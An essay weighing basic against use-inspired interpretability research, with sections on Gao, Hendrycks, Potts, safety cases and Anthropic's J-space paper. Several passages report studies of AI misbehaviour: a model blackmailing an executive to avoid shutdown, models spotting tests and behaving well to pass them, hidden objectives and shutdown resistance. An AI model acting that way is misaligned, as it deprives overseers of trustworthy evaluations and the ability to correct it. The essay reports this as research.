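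An idea can find its second use only if someone keeps working on it until then. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this is harder in machine learning because researchers judge so much work on shared benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems. A new approach has to compete with methods that have been tuned for years. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, neural networks looked weaker than a rival method, support vector machines, on the benchmarks of the day, and much of the field moved away from them. Neural machine translation also existed for years before it could beat the statistical systems that had the best benchmark results.

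These cases show that benchmarks can delay an idea, but because all the ideas later succeeded, we can't tell from them how many others were abandoned because of benchmarks. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that in translation, benchmarks eventually confirmed that the neural approach was better. They want to keep benchmarks but use several kinds of evaluation side by side, and they ask for protected venues for work that nobody can yet compare and for longer-term funding. Barez, a co-author, also helped write the proposal for actionable interpretability.

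They criticize machine learning as a whole, where thousands of people try to raise the same scores. The DeepMind team avoids the worst of this problem by letting each project choose and replace its own proxy task. But the team's advice to drop a line of exploration that yields no proxy task after a few weeks would also work against ideas that are slow to show their value.

The team concedes that undirected research may produce more of the largest breakthroughs. But it thinks curiosity already has more than enough followers, and it replies that researchers must choose between looking for new options (exploring) and making the most of one they have (exploiting). In its view, persevering with a great idea is easy compared with knowing which ideas are great. The time limit forces a decision, and a researcher who gives up one approach may try another on the same problem.

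This reply depends on how often great ideas look promising early, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one idea in twenty is great and that it takes 26 weeks to find out for certain. A researcher who sees every idea through finishes two a year and finds an average of 0.1 great ideas a year. Now suppose the researcher checks each idea after two weeks and continues only with the promising ones. If 80% of the great ideas and 20% of the others look promising by then, 23% of all ideas go forward. The average idea then takes 2 + 0.23 × 24 = 7.5 weeks, and the researcher finds about 0.28 great ideas a year. But if only 20% of the great ideas look promising early, the same share as the others, the researcher finds about 0.08 a year, which is worse than never checking.

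So a short time limit is a good policy only where great ideas tend to look good early. Lotfi and colleagues collected examples of ideas that looked bad early, and the DeepMind team has had projects that went on for months without producing useful results. Neither the examples nor the team's experience shows how often great ideas look good early.

### Why safety might need nearly complete understanding

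The argument from safety is older than the DeepMind post. By 2023 interpretability researchers were borrowing a distinction from physics between fundamental work, which looks for better ways to think about the structure of what networks learn, and applied work, which uses existing methods to find particular representations or circuits. Those who favoured fundamental work pointed out that existing methods could find things researchers looked for but could not list everything a network contained. They suspected that better methods might add little safety until they were nearly complete, because an auditor who can read most of a model still can't rule out a dangerous plan in the rest, especially if the model is trying to hide one. One of the main hopes at the time was dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. DeepMind has since cut back its work on sparse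 autoencoders.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, restated the case as his personal opinion in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He wants to understand fully how neural networks work, for two reasons. First, observing a model's behaviour often isn't enough to tell which explanation of it is right, for instance when the model may be scheming. Gao compares studying behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which takes many experiments and can mislead, whereas a proper debugger reveals many wrong assumptions at once. Second, he thinks AGI will probably look very different from current models. Developers who understand why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working, which they can't tell if they only adjusted settings until the problem went away.

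A commenter on Gao's post adds that pragmatic methods may work only up to a point. When developers use an internal warning signal to correct a model, they create pressure towards models that misbehave without triggering it. A deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause of the misbehavior instead, and might be harder to evade.

Gao still wants research to have feedback, and he proposes two kinds of measurement. Researchers can write an explanation of when a feature is active, replace the real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and measure how much worse the model performs. They can also disable everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to work up to the stricter ones.

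Gao thinks he and his colleagues are succeeding. In 2022 researchers published a circuit for a simple behaviour that contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and it left out another major type of component. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. He notes that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trains new models that are easier to interpret, whereas the earlier researchers studied an existing model. He hopes to build a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and to learn from it how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

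Gao's programme has a better claim to Pasteur's quadrant than Bau's does, although its daily work looks like Bohr's quadrant. Somebody might spend a day working out what six components do in a model that nobody would deploy. A scientist who only wanted to know how networks compute could be satisfied with the main mechanism and leave the exceptions to others. Gao wants a complete explanation for safety reasons, because a dangerous behaviour might sit in the exceptions. That requirement determines which tests he uses and when he would call a circuit explained. Safety has less influence on which behaviours his team studies, because almost any behaviour will do for practice.

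### A recent result that began with a question

A project from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows what research can produce when it starts with a question instead of a task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models have developed anything comparable to the workspace described by global workspace theory, an influential account of the human brain. The theory holds that specialised processes do most of the brain's work separately and unconsciously. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace that many of these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues took no position on whether models have experiences.

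People can usually put their conscious thoughts into words, so the researchers looked for activations that a model is in a position to put into words. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures what happens when an activation changes slightly. A small change at layer ℓ alters the final layer's activations at the same word and at later words, which in turn alters what the model is likely to write. The Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities. In any single text it also reflects peculiarities of that text, so the researchers averaged it over word positions and a thousand texts:

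J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and position t. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for words, ranks the words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Each word also has its own direction at each layer. *J-space* is the researchers' name for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

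A word's presence on the list doesn't prove that the model uses it, so the researchers tested this by changing the model's activations. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears on the list at the middle layers although it isn't in the text. If the activation has a coordinate of 3.0 along "spider" and 0.5 along "ant", the researchers swap the two numbers, leave everything else unchanged and let the model continue. It then answers 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap changed the answer to match the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

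To test whether the "ant" direction contains some "6", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals worked only earlier in the network, as expected if the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs. They also built representations of the unspoken concept by a different method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

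Much of what a model does bypasses its J-space directions. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Removing the most active J-space directions reduced performance on multi-step reasoning to near zero but barely changed performance on multiple-choice questions.

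The evidence that many processes share one representation is weaker. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents a clear example in which exchanging France for China changes the answers about capital, language, continent and currency. Across sixteen kinds of question, Gurnee and colleagues got the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. The exchange worked best for countries and badly for number words. Some of the failures may be due to the lens rather than the model, since the lens has directions only for single words or pieces of words.

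The same paper reports several uses. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns it faces shutdown and could blackmail the executive responsible. Before the model had written anything, its list included "fake" and "fictional", and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed 28 directions for words of this kind, it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. This suggests that recognising the test had prevented some bad behaviour, if the directions carry no other relevant information, which is hard to establish. The team also examined a model that colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared on its list even for unrelated questions, while the logit lens, a simpler and older method, found neither.

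The researchers also tried a new way to train models. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles that fitted the situation. Its average dishonesty score on a later test about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody interrupted it during the test. Removing the directions for ethical words raised the score back to 0.22, so the training seems to have worked largely through the representations the researchers had predicted.

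This is good evidence for Jack Lindsey's way of working, which is to start with a question and follow it until something testable turns up. It is weaker evidence that such research leads to uses nobody can foresee. Anyone at an AI company who set out to read a model's unspoken thoughts could have guessed that safety auditors would want to read them, and the paper that reported the discovery also described the uses. The work had real scientific interest too. In the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, describe several rounds of exchanges with Lindsey, during which Anthropic revised its report, partly in response to their questions. Anthropic has released code for the method, so other researchers can check it on open models.

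### Are neural networks too complex to explain?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thinks trying to reverse-engineer networks is a mistake. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he argues that large models are complex systems, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules. A modern model's weights fill terabytes, and Hendrycks doubts that anyone could condense them into an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. If someone could, the model probably didn't need to be so large. A condensed explanation would also leave out rare cases, where the risks often are.

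Hendrycks thinks the record supports him. In 2021 researchers found that a neuron that seemed to have a clear meaning responded to quite different sentences when they changed the dataset. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months on one circuit in a model with 70 billion parameters, and its explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks would therefore put fewer resources into this research, though he would still look inside models. He favours starting from representations spread across many neurons and using them to control behaviour, much as steering does.

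Christopher Potts (2025) answers sceptics of this kind, without naming Hendrycks, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so understanding them should be easier than understanding living things, and biologists are not discouraged. A researcher can record every activation in a model, repeat a run exactly and change one number, which no biologist can do with a brain. This access makes the experiments easier but does not make the explanation any shorter.

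A better answer to the worry about length is that people could divide the explanation up, as they do with anatomy, and consult the part they need. But another commenter on Gao's post pointed out that to be certain of the answer to even one question about a model, a person must also show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which brings back all the detail. So Hendrycks's objection is strongest against the guarantee sought in the argument from safety, and much weaker against partial explanations such as the J-space. The J-space covers only a small share of a model's activity, but it still lets researchers predict how an intervention will change an answer. It is also closer to the kind of research Hendrycks recommends than to a neuron-by-neuron account. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but defends pursuing it because the benefits of success would be very large.

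Potts thinks the sceptics are unfair about interpretability's track record. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining image classifiers to build a better classifier, and research on how models track word order helped models handle much longer texts. He also lists fields that people once dismissed as irrelevant, such as number theory before modern encryption, though such a list omits the fields that stayed irrelevant. He concedes more about safety. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no study of its internals played a part. In August 2025 Potts felt he still had no success story to point to. Anthropic's blackmail test is a candidate, but an auditor would want to see the lens find a problem that behavioural testing had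 missed in an unaltered model. Potts would invest in interpretability for the long term and rely on adversarial behavioural testing for now. He also advises the field to diversify away from safety, which suits Bau's reasons for doing the work much better than Gao's.

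## The view that interpretability should seek understanding and use together

Someone who thinks the DeepMind team and its critics are each partly right can ask for research that does what both want. *Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, takes this proposal from Stokes and recommends focusing on practical problems while still aiming to understand the relevant phenomena deeply. By then the disagreement was prominent enough that Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed an ICML workshop to encourage debate about it (*Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*).

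The paper describes one side as applying simple techniques and making incremental progress, and the other as taking bigger risks to build new tools and theory. It compares this to an older debate in innovation economics about how to balance basic and applied science to speed up technological progress. It suggests that pursuing understanding and use together could produce solutions that generalise to new conditions, and that researchers would know where those solutions should and should not work. It also claims that researchers on either side would innovate faster if they moved towards use-inspired basic research.

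### The parallel with innovation economics

Both debates concern how to divide limited people and money between work that will be useful soon and work that might be useful later. Barez and colleagues consider how to divide resources among interpretability's orientations an open, nontechnical problem, so economists may well have something to teach the field.

Stokes sorted research by its aims, whereas the two sides in interpretability differ over methods and risk, with one preferring simple techniques and the other new theory. Leo Gao wants complete explanations for the sake of safety, so a practical need shapes his ambitious research. Some of the DeepMind team's pragmatic projects produce general claims about how models work. Both sides therefore already do some research in Pasteur's quadrant. Two people could accept Stokes's scheme and still disagree about whether to spend next year on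 probes or on a fully interpretable GPT-1, because they disagree about how much understanding safety requires and how soon.

The economics also concerns a larger scale than a single project, since Bush and Stokes asked how a country should support science over decades. *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research* (2026) points out that models like theirs explain why science matters for technology but offer few tools for judging the potential of an individual paper, which is roughly the judgement a researcher has to make when choosing a project.

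### Does a mechanism show where a solution will fail?

Knowing a solution's limits can be worth a lot even if the solution itself gets no better. In an invented example, a monitor for dishonest answers is right in 95% of familiar cases, which make up 80% of the total, and in 55% of unfamiliar ones. Its overall accuracy is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.87

so it gets 13% of cases wrong. Suppose the company can afford to have people check a fifth of the answers, and that these people never make mistakes. If they check answers at random, the error rate falls to 0.8 × 13% = 10.4%. If they know which cases are unfamiliar and check exactly those, it falls to 0.8 × 5% = 4%.

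Ordinary testing can find the weak spots that testers think to look for. Understanding the mechanism adds something only if it reveals weak spots that nobody has tested yet, which it sometimes can. For example, one circuit completes "Anna" with "Petrova" because the full name appeared earlier in the text. Anyone who knows how the circuit works can predict, without running the model, that it won't help when the surname hasn't appeared yet.

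This limit applies only to the circuit. The model might still complete "Marie" with "Curie" at the first mention because it has memorised the name in some other way. Disabling the circuit would therefore block only one of the ways the model can complete names. In practice, other components sometimes compensate for a disabled one.

How much researchers can learn about a solution's failures from understanding a mechanism therefore depends on the solution. If a monitor reads a particular representation, researchers who know what the model uses it for can look for situations where the model could lie without it. If the solution is meant to prevent a behaviour entirely, they need to know every way the model can produce it, and they learn little about the others from understanding one. In both cases they can predict some failures but can't rule out others. Ruling them out would take something close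 to the complete understanding Gao wants, so the most demanding version of the paper's promise would require something like the ambitious programme.

Google DeepMind expected probes built from a few sparse autoencoder features to generalise better than ordinary probes to unfamiliar data, because people could interpret them. They mostly didn't. This is evidence against the idea that a classifier becomes robust when its parts have readable labels, but it is weaker evidence about causal explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses a definition by Ayonrinde and Jaburi on which a mechanistic explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a step-by-step causal chain and make testable predictions. A list of labelled features doesn't supply the causal chain.

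Few explanations of large models are precise enough to test the idea properly. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative, relying more on human judgement than on compact mathematical principles. An engineer might learn from a qualitative explanation that a monitor will get worse on longer texts, but probably not the length at which to stop trusting it.

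Partial understanding can also give people false confidence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites a 2023 statement by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which argued against AI regulation by falsely claiming that recent advances had solved the problem of AI models being black boxes.

### Safety cases as the use

An earlier essay, *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, applied Stokes's idea to AI safety as a whole soon after the 2024 veto of SB-1047, a California AI bill. It proposed the safety case as the specific use to guide the research. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

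The essay's model is nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires engineers to show that a new reactor design has a theoretical core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year. They work out how accidents could unfold and estimate the probability of each step. To take an invented case, suppose the main cooling pump has a 10% chance of failing in a year, the backup fails to start 1% of the time, and the operators then fail to restore cooling 5% of the time. The chance of damage is

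0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005

or 1 in 20,000 per year, which is within the limit. But if the pumps share a power supply, the backup might fail in 10% of the cases where the main pump does. The chance of damage is then 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, which is five times the limit.

Engineers can check a system's drawings for a shared power supply, but a trained model has no equivalent. A developer might run two lie detectors and multiply their error rates as if they were independent, when both rely on the same representation and miss the same lies. Whether different detectors share a representation is a good problem for Pasteur's quadrant, because the developer needs the answer and it would also reveal something general about how models represent lying.

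According to the essay, basic science should help in several ways. A safety case that has to hold across many settings needs general foundations. To examine how a safety case's conclusions depend on its assumptions, researchers need to state those assumptions and the domain where they apply. The essay also claims that a well-chosen use can improve how research is done, apart from any benefit to society. It draws on the historian of science Peter Galison, who described "trading zones" where groups with different scientific cultures work together on an object that means something different to each. During the Second World War, for example, physicists and radio engineers collaborated on radio transmitters. The engineers got new tools from the physicists' theory, and the physicists learned to think in terms of inputs and outputs, which later influenced quantum electrodynamics.

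That is one successful case, and both groups could build and test the transmitter, whereas a safety case for advanced AI is still hypothetical. The essay acknowledges that nobody can currently make one for sufficiently advanced systems, and it leaves the details of the safety cases that should inspire research to future work. It also argues that basic researchers should be free to follow their curiosity, even if that leads them away from the original problem. Pasteur began with a manufacturer whose beets had stopped producing alcohol. Until someone writes down what a particular AI safety case lacks, safety cases will guide the choice of research problems much more loosely than the manufacturer's problem guided Pasteur.

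### Agreeing on what explanations are for

Moshkovitz and colleagues (2026) think much of the field lacks a clear use. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, they argue that explanations of AI models, from those that highlight important inputs to those based on sparse autoencoders, rarely influence real work, and that people often discard them without doing anything differently. They base this on an analysis of recent papers at three large machine learning conferences and a survey of practitioners. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, traces the collaboration to a 2023 workshop on putting explainable AI into action.

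Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to formulate problems clearly, say what an evaluation is supposed to measure, and build systems in which people's responses to explanations feed back into the process. These are the "foundations" in the paper's title, rather than theories of how neural networks work. They would strengthen the use side of use-inspired basic research, because a practical need can guide a project only if the researcher knows who has the need and what would satisfy it.

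Still, a field doesn't have to settle all its objectives before it studies anything. Pasteur didn't know at the start that brewers needed to control how much air reached the yeast. He learned this by studying fermentation. Interpretability researchers may likewise learn what auditors need by investigating a few strange models. The case for settling objectives first is strongest when the intended user is already known, such as a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis, because researchers can ask what would change the doctor's decision.

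The company Goodfire describes interpretability as both a science and a source of engineering tools. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, it expects a "tree of scientific discovery" to bear fruit in expected and unexpected ways. It wants tools that show how representations form, reveal problems, trace them to their causes, and allow precise edits that fix them. It compares this to software engineering, where people take for granted that they can understand, edit and debug a program. Goodfire has a commercial interest in people believing that the science will lead to such tools, so its optimism is weak evidence that the science will do so.

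### What researchers would do differently

Applied researchers move towards Pasteur's quadrant when they keep investigating after solving the immediate problem. The DeepMind team studying shutdown resistance could have done so, but it stopped after finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when told that shutdown took priority over the maths problems it was solving.

Researchers doing use-inspired basic research would go on to ask a more general question about how models choose between a task and an instruction that conflicts with it. They could vary the task, the wording and the model, and try to predict when resistance would return. An answer would be worth the extra months if similar conflicts keep appearing in new systems, unless a sentence in the instructions fixes each one, in which case the team was right to move on. Nobody can be sure after one investigation, so there is reason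 to follow up at least some of the cases that look solved.

The researcher may also have to use a tool differently. *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* counts a technique as interpretability only if it relies on human understanding of a model's internal computation. Training a probe and using it only as a classifier doesn't qualify, but it would start to if the researcher used the probe to work out what the model represents and to predict when its readings will become unreliable.

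A basic researcher would have to change which problems they study. Potts believes that deep causal theories always end up transforming science and engineering, but also wants researchers to analyse problems that matter instead of toy ones chosen to show off a method. Researchers often choose toy problems because they can finish them. A dishonest answer from a large model matters more than how a small model handles quotation marks, but it is much harder to explain completely. Switching to important problems could slow a basic researcher down if those problems are all too hard for present methods. So the ICML paper's claim that both kinds of researcher would innovate faster is more plausible for those who can find a problem that is both important and manageable.

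### Starting from a behaviour that matters

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which explores first and validates last, has found some problems like that. Google DeepMind notes that the team may start from a surprising behaviour instead of a question. When that behaviour worries safety auditors, the work has a use from the beginning but no fixed measure of success.

Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's existing alignment tests found that the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Lindsey's team made a steering vector for test awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, the measured rate rose to roughly 8%. The most effective vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and vectors from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the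 work the field had put into them.

Google DeepMind takes this as evidence that researchers can do important work with a very incomplete understanding of a model. That seems right for detecting the problem, since the 0% rate clearly couldn't be trusted. The 8% rate is harder to interpret because steering with the vector might have done more than remove the model's suspicion that it was being tested. If it also made the model more careless or less ethical, the 8% doesn't measure how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The DeepMind team names such side effects as a core difficulty. To rule them out, researchers need to know more about what the vector does, which is a practical reason to keep studying it after the audit.

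Anthropic's later research on the J-space moved partly in this direction by removing individual word directions related to fiction and pretence from the same model. Anthropic also tried to explain how models hold information they can put into words, which is a far more general question than whether one model passed an audit honestly. The steering work alone is close to Edison's quadrant, while a programme that continues from the audit to the general question belongs in Pasteur's. Lindsey's way of working allows this because it doesn't require a measurable task at every stage.

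### When one aim is easier to measure

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, argues that a project is unlikely to serve both aims for long. It describes two scoreboards, one for whether researchers have learned something real about how a model represents, computes or generalises, and one for whether a method improved a chosen metric, such as how often the model deceives. A method can do well on either one and badly on the other. The essay warns that researchers who use both may come to count only "the metric moved" as progress and treat what they learned about the model as an afterthought.

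Studying a model's internals takes extra work, which makes this more likely. A practical test compares the researchers who do that work with people who merely changed the prompt or the training data, and the researchers will often lose. If the score decides which projects continue, the projects that beat the simpler method will survive, whether or not they explained anything. The essay warns that researchers may end up slower than pure engineers at improving the score and less free than pure scientists to follow what they find. Its example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words and could fail both to explain the model and to improve the score. It advises researchers to commit to one goal or the other.

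This resembles the "perverse law" of Bowman's committee, under which applied research drives out pure research, but here it happens within a single project. Pasteur's career shows that understanding and use can coexist as aims, but not that they will when a deadline is close and only one of them produces a measurable result.

The essay's argument depends on the score deciding what survives. Otherwise, losing to a simpler method would show only that the new method isn't the best way to get the result, not that the explanation behind it was false or uninteresting. Pasteur had to answer chemists who thought fermentation didn't require living yeast, and better beer wouldn't have settled that dispute. So the objection counts against judging use-inspired basic research by practical metrics alone, not against Pasteur's quadrant itself.

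Dropping practical metrics wouldn't solve the problem either, because researchers can also end up pursuing a measure of understanding instead of understanding itself. The accuracy scores in the DeepMind team's work on sparse autoencoders were supposed to track understanding, but the team didn't learn much as the scores improved.

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, suggests that researchers say what pattern of behaviour an idea predicts in modern models, then design an experiment to look for that pattern instead of trying to top a leaderboard. This is a better way to judge the scientific half of an interpretability project, and a team could do it alongside a practical test. For example, a team that builds a lie detector and claims to know which representation it reads could predict a kind of lie that the detector will miss, and ask people outside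 the project to check. If the prediction comes true, the detector might deserve another six months of work even if it loses to a simpler method, while a detector that wins might need to come with a warning if the prediction fails.

Someone would still have to fund those six months without getting a better score, and an AI company with a release date has an obvious reason to refuse.

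## Can projects be placed in the scheme, and does research in Pasteur's quadrant achieve more?

A funder deciding whether to pay for those extra months would want to know whether the project is use-inspired basic research, and whether such research tends to achieve more than other research. Stokes's critics doubt that anyone can reliably tell which quadrant a project belongs in, and few people have measured whether the quadrant affects how much a project achieves.

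### Whose motive counts?

Stokes classified research by what guides it, but people working on the same experiment can have different motives. A doctoral student may study a model's false statements because the puzzle is interesting. The student's supervisor may hope to make AI safer, and the company paying for the computers may want fewer complaints from customers. The project gets one place in Stokes's table, but he gave no rule for choosing among the three motives.

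People also misreport their motives. Buck describes interviews by Venkatesh Narayanamurti and Toluwalogo Odumosu for their book *Cycles of Invention and Discovery*. Some energy researchers admitted in confidence that they wrote vaguely in proposals and reports to placate the officials who managed their funding, for example by avoiding the word "device". Anyone who sorted these projects by their paperwork might have put them in Bohr's quadrant. In AI safety the incentive may be the opposite, because a researcher who is simply curious about a network has a reason to mention safety when applying to a safety funder.

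The directors of several federally funded energy research centres refused to build prototypes, arguing that building them would no longer be science. Narayanamurti and Odumosu blame the refusal on the division between basic and applied research. Stokes could have used the episode to support his scheme, because researchers would have less to hide from a funder that recognised use-inspired basic research. But a new category doesn't make motives easier to observe, and it gives applicants another motive to claim.

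Even people who know Stokes's book well can disagree about where work belongs. One of the education researchers whom Klahr accuses of misreading Stokes wrote that all work in the learning sciences is in Pasteur's quadrant. Two management scholars went further and suggested that academics in Bohr's or Edison's quadrant probably don't belong in a professional school. Klahr thinks his field has work in all four quadrants and is richer for it. Stokes reserved the unnamed quadrant for research that aims at neither basic understanding nor use. Klahr's examples for it include meta-analyses of classroom practices and early work on curricula, because many of these efforts neither advance basic knowledge nor have immediate practical implications. But Stokes counted research as use-inspired if a use guided it, even if that use wasn't immediate, and people who compare classroom practices presumably have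 teaching in mind.

Some of these disagreements arise because both axes are matters of degree. That is a smaller problem than hidden motives, because two people can agree that a use guides one project more than another even if they disagree on where to draw the line.

### Cycles of discovery and invention

Narayanamurti and Odumosu, writing with Lee Vinsel in *Issues in Science and Technology*, want to drop the words "basic" and "applied." They object that these categories depend on a researcher's motives at the time, which reveal little about what the research eventually does. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg made a similar point in 1982. He thought it pointless to sort research by motive when people who believed they were doing applied work had made some of the most fundamental breakthroughs. Shichijo, Sedita and Baba cite this argument in *How does the entrepreneurial orientation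 of scientists affect their scientific performance?* (2013).

The proposed replacement is a cycle of discovery and invention. *Discovery* means creating new knowledge about the world, and *invention* means creating knowledge that results in a tool, device or process for a specific purpose. An invention may come from a discovery or an earlier invention, and may itself make a discovery possible.

The three authors trace the cycle through six Nobel prizes in physics connected with modern communications. The winners of the 1956 prize had to invent a working transistor to demonstrate the transistor effect. Engineers later developed a type of transistor that conducts in a very thin layer, which gave physicists a convenient way to study electricity in two dimensions. Klaus von Klitzing used it to discover that a certain voltage rises in uniform steps. Two other prizewinners built layered semiconductors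 that made faster switches and better lasers possible. Horst Störmer and Daniel Tsui used that work to find what looked like particles with a third of an electron's charge, and their research contributed to transistors for mobile phones.

The authors criticize Stokes for letting his two paths, understanding and technology, meet only in use-inspired basic research. Von Klitzing's discovery supports them, because it depended on an industrial device, yet they class it as discovery and nothing in their account suggests that a practical need guided it. But all six of their examples won Nobel prizes, so the examples show that knowledge can move in both directions between understanding and technology, but not how often it does or whether a funder can make it happen.

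Buck admits that "discovery" and "invention" sound a lot like basic and applied research. He thinks the new terms are still useful because they shift attention from a scientist's initial motives to how each activity contributes to the other.

There is some evidence that crossing the boundary between basic and applied research doesn't harm science. In *Simultaneous pursuit of discovery and invention in the US Department of Energy*, Goldstein and Narayanamurti (2018) studied nearly 4,000 awards made from 2010 to 2015, including those from ARPA-E, a branch of the department designed to work across this boundary. The odds of producing both a publication and a patent were at least five times as high for ARPA-E awards as for similar awards elsewhere in the department. If 2% of the other awards produced both, for example, five times the odds would be about 9%. The study found no sign that the extra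 technology came at the expense of scientific knowledge.

ARPA-E may have chosen projects that would have produced both a paper and a patent anyway. These outputs also show what came out of a project, not what guided it, so the study supports the cycle model more directly than it supports Stokes.

Over fifty years, the cycle probably describes research better than four cells. But a researcher or funder has to choose a project before knowing what will come of it, and at that point they can still say what they want to find out and who needs the answer. If the project later changes direction, an observer can place each stage separately. Almost any discovery, wherever it began, has to go through Edison-like engineering before it becomes a product. Bohr and Pasteur differ in whether they had a use in mind while they were seeking the explanation. This is the best defence of Stokes, but it needs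 a way to tell what guided each stage of research without relying on people's own accounts.

### Four questions for placing a project

The four *placement questions* below are a way to infer a project's place in the scheme from the decisions its researchers make. They come from neither Stokes nor his critics, and nobody has tested whether different readers would reach the same answers.

| | Bohr | Edison | Pasteur |
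|---|---|---|---|
| **Why did the researchers choose this problem?** | They wanted to understand it | Somebody needed a solution | Somebody needed a solution that seemed to require understanding |
| **What ends the work?** | A good explanation | A solution that works | An explanation that also helps with the need |
| **What counts as success?** | Correct predictions | Better performance | Correct predictions that bear on the need |
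| **What general claim remains without the application?** | Nearly the whole result | Little or nothing | A claim about how something works |

To place a project in the scheme, it helps to ask whether the researchers would carry on if the practical problem disappeared, and whether they would stop if somebody found an easy fix that explained nothing. A student, a supervisor and a company may give different reasons for a project, but they can usually agree on when it stopped and which results they counted as a success.

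In a 2024 study, for example, Javier Ferrando and colleagues looked for an internal sign that a language model recognises the person or thing in a question. They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and separated those the model could recall facts about from those it couldn't. Then they searched sparse autoencoders for features active on only one of the two groups, and found both kinds. Strengthening an "unknown" feature could make a chat model decline to answer a question about someone it knew, and strengthening a "known" feature could make it invent facts about a person who didn't exist.

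The DeepMind team gives the study as an example of exploratory work, in which curiosity guides day-to-day decisions. But people badly want models to stop inventing facts, and the team advises researchers to explore where useful tasks are likely to turn up. A practical need therefore seems to have influenced the researchers' choice of general area more than their choice of exact question.

The researchers could stop once they had found the features and shown that these affected the model's answers, without producing a chatbot that made fewer mistakes. Someone who wanted only fewer mistakes would have tried rewording the instructions first.

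*What counts as success?* The steering served mainly as evidence that the explanation was true, and less as a practical test. It changed whether the model answered, but the DeepMind team points out that there are many ways to find a direction that disrupts a model's willingness to answer, so the effect alone would prove little. The team considers the result interesting because the search for the features had made no reference to refusing to answer.

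Two general claims remain without the hoped-for application of reducing false answers. The first is that models represent whether they recognise something. The second is about method, that sparse autoencoders can reveal things researchers didn't know to look for.

These answers put the study in Pasteur's quadrant, fairly close to the border with Bohr's. The DeepMind team later judged that the study had mattered more as evidence about sparse autoencoders than for its findings on hallucination. That judgement doesn't change the placement, because Stokes didn't classify research by its results. But it does show a weakness in the question about general claims, because "This tool is good for exploration" is a general claim that would still hold without the application, yet it isn't quite knowledge of how something works. If the study had produced nothing else, reasonable readers could disagree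 about whether it belonged in the upper row.

### How much research is in Pasteur's quadrant?

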